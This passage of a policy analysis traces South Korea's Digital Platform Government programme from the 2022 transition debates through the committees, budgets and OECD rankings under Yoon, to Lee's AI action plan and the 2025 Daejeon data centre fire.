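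Ahn sided with the science ministry, proposing on 1 May that its minister act as the "control tower" for the platform. The committee hesitated because of the interior ministry's control over public data. Wi Jeong-hyun, a professor at Chung-Ang University, also thought the science ministry should lead, but he expected the interior ministry to be slow to share data in that case. The ministries then responsible for administration and information technology had already clashed in 2004 over a shared government data centre.

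Another weakness of Ahn's proposal was that, with the reorganisation of the ministries postponed, the science minister would have had to direct other ministers of equal rank. Ahn had wanted a deputy prime minister for science to solve this problem.

Koh preferred to keep the job out of the ministries. On 7 April he said that a committee directly under the president would carry out the plan, and the task force's final proposal included such a committee, with officials and private experts as members and its own secretariat. This would put the president's authority behind efforts to get data from ministries that refused to share it, but it would not settle which ministry did the daily work. The official who spoke to Kum and Boo on 6 May still described the presidential committee as only the best option, followed by the prime minister's office and then a single ministry.

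The transition committee closed that day without naming a lead ministry. Task 11 went jointly to the science ministry, the interior ministry and the privacy regulator. On 11 May the new science minister, Lee Jong-ho, told reporters that his ministry must play a key role, according to Asia Economy's *Lee Jong-ho*. Koh's option eventually won. Yoon launched the digital platform committee on 2 September, according to the Presidential Committee on Digital Platform Government's *Starting the Journey to Digital Platform Government* (2023).

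### Objections to the plan

Some critics doubted that the plan was new. In Lee's *Expert Diagnosis on 'Digital Platform Government'*, Moon Hyung-nam, a professor at Sookmyung Women's University, saw little difference between the plan and "Government 3.0", an earlier programme for sharing government data. He feared that ministries would pay twice for similar systems under a new name. He had a point, because KCA mentions a government plan from February 2021 that already called for shared data and data-based policy, with uses from crime prevention to immigration checks. The 2022 plan mainly added the automatic notices, a larger role for companies and the promise to open data by default.

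In an article for the World Economic Forum (2023), the Korean side gave a different reason for starting again. It said that platform companies had accustomed people to personal service and that the pandemic had raised their expectations of the state. This explains why the government wanted better services, but does not address Moon's worry about duplicate spending.

The technical objections were more concrete. Ministries and local governments recorded the same facts in different formats, so connecting their systems would not make the data usable. Wi thought three years was too short for this reason. Lee Sang-yong, head of the data company Datastreams, added that technology firms were already short of staff. Kim Chang-kyung, a member of the science and education subcommittee, defended the three-year schedule and wanted to shorten it. But another committee official admitted that the plan needed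 huge investment in computing and might produce only a giant portal for government business. Geum, Boo and Lee reported both views in April in *Challenges from Massive Data Integration... Yoon Administration's Operation Within Term Unlikely*.

Lee Seong-yeop, a professor at Korea University, suggested leaving the combination and analysis of data to private companies. The internet companies Naver and Kakao had shown that they could run a busy service when they took over vaccine bookings after the government's system failed. But tax and health records are far more sensitive than vaccine bookings, and giving private companies access to them would add to the privacy problem.

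Privacy was the most serious objection because it concerned the plan's central promise. According to Geum and colleagues, the law required ministries to get a person's consent each time they shared that person's data. Changing it would take votes from the opposition Democratic Party, which held 172 seats. Critics also feared a "Big Brother" state if one database joined the records of the tax, welfare and interior ministries. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, said parliament had passed the privacy law to prevent exactly this. He added that some people want the government to tell them about services they haven't asked about, and others do not.

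Ryu Je-myeong answered that the task force was still studying whether it needed to change the law or could find a technical solution. (Geum and colleagues present Ryu as head of the task force, but Koh led it.) In May the task force promised new security rules, stronger protection of personal data and measures to limit the damage from leaks. MyData would give people more say over where their records went. In a May 2023 interview, Yoo raised the same worries about concentration, misuse and leaks, and was told that the government would set up a protection system covering the public and private sectors.

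These measures address theft and careless handling. Choi's objection applies even if no data is stolen, because a government office would be combining a family's records without the family asking it to. The government could have met this objection by sending automatic notices only to people who had signed up for them. That would have preserved consent but missed many of the people Yoon most wanted to reach, who do not know what to ask for.

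## What was carried out under Yoon and after

### The digital platform committee and its roadmap

Yoon launched the digital platform committee on 2 September 2022 with Koh Jean, who had led the task force, as its chair. Koh and 18 other private members sat with the finance, science and interior ministers and the head of the privacy regulator. Ahn is not on the full list of private members in Cha's *President Yoon's Direct Digital Platform Government Committee Launches Today*. Most of the private members ran technology businesses or taught at universities, and one came from a consumer organisation. Ha Jung-woo, head of an AI laboratory at Naver, chaired the subcommittee on AI and data. The other five subcommittees covered infrastructure, services, working methods, industry and information security.

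The committee could legally only advise. Cha reports in *President Yoon's Direct Digital Platform Government Committee Launched* that its staff director, Ryu Je-myeong, told reporters that Yoon considered it advisory in form but not in practice, and had asked members to tell him directly about any obstacles. The committee was to plan, coordinate and evaluate projects and report to the cabinet every quarter, but the ministries kept their own systems. If a ministry refused to share data, Koh could appeal to Yoon, but only as long as Yoon stayed in office and remained interested.

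The Presidential Committee on Digital Platform Government presented its roadmap on 14 April 2023 and set most of its targets for 2026. By then, people would be able to use more than 1,500 public services with one login, and an AI "benefit notifier" would cover 1,021 welfare services, according to Asia Business Daily's *Integration of Over 1,500 Public Services by 2026*. The committee expected to save citizens 2 trillion won a year in time and costs by no longer requiring them to attach documents. It would also open 220 services, such as booking a vehicle inspection, to private apps. It planned to connect Government24, Hometax and Bokjiro in 2024 and to end paper attachments in 2025.

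The roadmap differed from the 2022 plan in two ways that mattered for privacy. Offices would share a person's records with that person's consent, which partly answered the objection that the state would combine files without asking. The task force had wanted MyData in every industry, but the roadmap's 2026 target covered only "major sectors" (public services, finance and telecommunications).

The Yoon government kept the commercial side that Ahn had stressed in May 2022, with targets for 10,000 software-service companies and five AI "unicorns". But Seo Hyeong-jun (2023), in a study for the journal *Informatization Policy*, sorted the detailed tasks by the kind of platform they would produce and found that they focused mainly on integrating the government's own systems.

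The government proposed spending 405 billion won on the digital platform government project in 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *400 Billion Invested to Accelerate Yoon's Pledge for a 'Digital Platform Government'*. For 2024 it proposed 926.2 billion won, more than twice as much, in the same budget that cut research funding. Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Government Shows Commitment to Digital Transformation* lists 75.8 billion won for moving old systems to the cloud, 14.1 billion for MyData and 11 billion for services built on large AI models. The 2024 total combined projects from many ministries, and parliament had not yet reviewed it, so it is better evidence of Yoon's priorities than of actual spending.

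### What became of the promises

Lee Jae-myung's government published the Korea AI Action Plan in February 2026. The government had no reason to flatter Yoon's project and some reason to present it as unfinished, but it kept much of it. For continuity, the plan called for ministries to quickly carry out the sound parts of the digital platform committee's policies. It also repeated three promises from the 2022 plan: one ID for every government service, no paper copies of records the state already holds, and welfare that arrives without an application.

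Koh's committee reported some results in 2024. Jeong Sol, in *디지털에서 AI로, 다시 살펴볼 보완점* ("From digital to AI: gaps to look at again"), mentions fewer procedures that require a certified seal, fewer documents to submit, mobile identification for Koreans abroad, and a service that lets people view their medical records in one place.

Companies were to benefit mainly from the "DPG Hub", the shared platform for data and AI. According to dpi.global, work on the hub's data lake, test facilities and access to large AI models was under way in 2023, and a further project in 2024 was to connect them. The committee and the science ministry held a progress meeting on 23 July 2024, which Asia Business Daily's *Public and Private Data Fusion* covered.

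The OECD's *Leveraging AI for government transformation* describes AI tools that officials received, including a system that summarises statements for labour inspectors and another that helps patent examiners search for earlier inventions. Eight of the 13 public institutions that the OECD surveyed used AI in their internal work.

| Promise of 2022 | Latest known status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open public data by default | Incomplete, February 2026 | Limits remained on court judgments and property registers (action plan) |
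| MyData in every industry | Under way, narrower target, 2023 | Three major sectors by 2026 (Presidential Committee on Digital Platform Government); funds proposed for 2024 (Asia Business Daily) |
| Special law | No sign of one, February 2026 | Data rules still spread over several general laws (action plan) |
| Single login | Still a goal, February 2026 | Plan for a single AI-based portal due by September 2026 (action plan) |
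| Fewer documents | Partly met, 2024 | The committee's own report (Jeong Sol) |
| AI tools for officials | In use in some offices; shared system due by end of 2026 | OECD; action plan |
| Large-model access for companies | Facilities under construction, 2023–24 | dpi.global; Asia Business Daily |

Nearly all of this evidence concerns what the government launched or funded. The 2 trillion won in savings was a forecast, and a count of linked services does not show whether a family claimed a benefit it would otherwise have missed. One of the few measured effects in the OECD review is that an AI system for drafting software tenders cut the time officials spent preparing documents by 70 percent. To improve measurement, the action plan called for tests with ordinary users before any service opens, with the senior official responsible taking part, and for public figures on loading times and breakdowns.

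The record on open data is especially mixed. By 2026 a site linked about 200 data platforms, so companies could find more data in one place. But they could not count on using it, because the action plan describes poor standardisation and outdated data. The plan repeats the negative principle almost as the task force had put it, with a promise to open all government material unless a law provides otherwise.

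The Constitutional Court removed Yoon on 4 April 2025, a month short of three years into the five-year timetable, so it would be unfair to count the 2026 targets as his failures. The special law and much of the opening of data, however, were due in the first two years. The opposition's control of parliament partly explains why the law was not passed on time. Procurement was another obstacle, which the task force had identified in 2022. According to the action plan, a public computer project worth more than 30 billion won still took at least three and a half years, including planning and feasibility reviews, which is longer than Yoon was in office.

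### The OECD's scores

The OECD gives South Korea its best marks, but they are weak evidence for Yoon's plan. In the 2023 edition of the OECD's Digital Government Index, the country scored 0.89 out of 1 for the maturity of AI in government, against an average of 0.53, and ranked first of 33 countries. The OECD review cites a 2022 source for that ranking, and Koh's committee didn't finish its roadmap until April 2023. The roadmap can therefore have contributed little to the score, much of which is probably due to earlier governments. In June 2023 the Presidential Committee on Digital Platform Government itself presented a first place in the OECD index as Korea's starting point.

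The index also gives credit for preparation, in the form of strategies, oversight bodies and transparency rules, as well as for actual use of AI. In the same review, the OECD asked for stronger ethical oversight and more openness about how agencies use AI, and public institutions reported that they struggled to compete with companies for skilled staff. None of the 13 institutions surveyed used AI for financial management, procurement or fraud prevention.

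The OECD's *Strengthening governance, investment, and skills for digital government* describes Korea's institutional arrangements as robust, but it lists eight bodies that share responsibility for AI in government, including the science ministry, the interior ministry, the privacy regulator and the intelligence service. In May 2022 the transition committee had left open which ministry would lead, and a presidential committee with advisory powers had not settled the question.

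### The National AI Committee and the AI Basic Act

Yoon set up a second presidential committee, for AI as a whole, on 26 September 2024. He chaired it himself, with 30 private members and ten ministers. Its secretary was the senior secretary for science, whose post Ahn had asked for in 2022. The *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024) lists Koh, by then the former chair of the digital platform committee, as head of the subcommittee on industry and the public sector.

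The new committee aimed to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. According to the OECD, its strategy called for 15 times as much computing capacity by 2030, 65 trillion won of private investment between 2024 and 2027, and the use of AI in 95 percent of the public sector by 2030. Much of this continued the 2022 tasks on AI chips, computing and government work, but the scale was new. In 2022 the transition committee had treated AI as one strategic technology among several, and its tasks included nothing like the national computing centre that Yoon now proposed to build with private investors.

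The 2022 tasks did not include AI safety, which the government took up in response to later events. In May 2024 Yoon hosted an international AI summit in Seoul, where safety was one of three agreed principles. By September he was describing deepfakes and fake news as threats to democracy, and his government's AI strategy included a safety research centre.

Parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which combined 19 bills, on 26 December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Its provisions on data, computing and support for start-ups resemble the industrial policy of 2022. The act also imposes duties of transparency, safety and accountability on companies that offer high-risk or generative AI. The nearest precedent for those duties is Yoon's campaign promise of "AI ethics".

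The government's own use of AI took longer to regulate. The interior ministry had no deadlines until the action plan of February 2026, which called for ethical standards for public bodies by the middle of the year and a way of assessing how public AI systems affect people's rights by the end of the year. By then, officials were already using AI for labour complaints and patent examinations.

### The Lee government's committee and action plan

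Lee replaced Yoon's AI committee with the National AI Strategy Committee. A decree of 4 September 2025 created the new committee and repealed the rules of its predecessor, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee*. The law firm Shin & Kim says in *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025) ("'AI control tower' committee takes shape") that the new committee can also coordinate policy between ministries and check whether they carry it out. It has 50 members instead of 45, and its private-sector vice-chair works full-time.

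The digital platform committee had no comparable successor of its own. The OECD does not count it among the eight bodies responsible for AI in government, and by February 2026 the ministries were carrying out the rest of its programme under the action plan. Some of its people stayed on, including Ha Jung-woo, who became Lee's senior secretary for AI and later vice-chair of the strategy committee. He held that post when Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished* (2026) covered the committee's first year.

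The action plan, which is also the national AI plan for 2026 to 2028, contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations. Each recommendation has a responsible ministry, and most have a deadline, often within a few months. The science ministry leads 121 recommendations and the interior ministry leads 25. This arrangement is stricter than the shared responsibility of the 2022 programme.

Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* reported that in May 2026 the committee found 288 of the 326 recommendations on schedule. That figure calls for caution because the ministries assessed themselves before experts in the committee reviewed the results, and because many recommendations only require a ministry to write a plan. The interior ministry, for example, can meet its deadline for the single portal by finishing a design for it. Progress on computing power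 was more concrete, with 13,000 advanced AI chips distributed.

### The outage and the data centre fire

At about 8.15 in the evening on 26 September 2025, three weeks after Lee's decree, workers in Daejeon were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a server room at the National Information Resources Service, which runs the state's data centres. One battery gave off sparks and started a fire that destroyed the room. Operators shut down the rest of the centre overnight, and all 709 government systems there stopped. The National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026) ("Directions for the governance and renewal of AI government infrastructure") describes the fire and the shutdown.

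The workers were moving the batteries to make the building safer. A fire at a private data centre in Pangyo in October 2022 had shown the danger of keeping batteries beside servers. Private operators then faced stricter legal rules, but the state did not begin separating its own batteries in Daejeon until 2024. In June 2025, almost 70 percent of the facilities housing the government's most important systems still had no separate battery room.

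More than 60 services, including Government24 and the postal bank, were back by 29 September, according to W.Media's *South Korea DC fire spotlights need for battery safety, disaster recovery* (2025). Two days later, about 15 percent of all affected systems and roughly half of the top-grade ones had been restored, Bizhankook's *Fire at the National Information Resources Service* reported. Engineers restored 693 systems in Daejeon by 14 November and moved the other 16 to Daegu by 30 December, 95 days after the fire. The Strategist's *South Korea held data domestically—and lost it in a fire* puts the permanent data loss at about 858 terabytes, though it also counts 745 affected systems instead of the official 709.

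None of the centre's systems had a live duplicate elsewhere that could take over at once. One agency had asked for disaster recovery for a top-grade system in March 2024, while Yoon was in office. The National AI Strategy Committee found that the data centre service refused the next month because it had not yet settled its policy. The digital platform committee had not made disaster recovery a priority either. The security measures in its 2023 roadmap dealt with intruders, compromised suppliers and misuse of personal data, but a platform that joins many services also needs a way to keep them running during a fire.

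The government had a warning before the fire, when its administrative network failed in November 2023. In the action plan, Lee's officials blamed the large failures of recent years on rigid procurement and leaders without technical knowledge. They wrote that layers of subcontractors and frequent changes of operator left nobody who knew a system's history. The Daejeon case partly fits this description, since the data centre service had about 300 officials and relied on roughly 1,000 contract workers.

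The National AI Strategy Committee plans to close the Daejeon centre by 2030. Classified data would stay in public data centres, and most other data would move to private clouds. Essential systems such as resident registration would have to recover within an hour. The committee also proposed a joint unit under the deputy prime minister for science to review the computer systems of every ministry. This is close to the "control tower" role that Ahn had proposed for the science minister in 2022. In November 2025 the interior ministry was still resisting a transfer of responsibilities between ministries, arguing that the government should first examine its spending and security standards.

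Ahn commented on the fire as a lawmaker of Yoon's party, which was by then in opposition. He wrote that the state had promised better disaster recovery after the Pangyo fire and the 2023 outage, but the new failure showed that these promises were "just words". He could not understand why the government was less well prepared than private companies. When experts pointed to a lack of money, he replied that "a budget is just another name for determination", according to Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheolsoo*. The refusal of April 2024 partly supports him, since the stated reason was an undecided policy, not a shortage of funds. His reported remarks did not mention the digital platform government, although Ahn had presented Yoon's programme to the public and Yoon had governed for most of the period Ahn was criticising.
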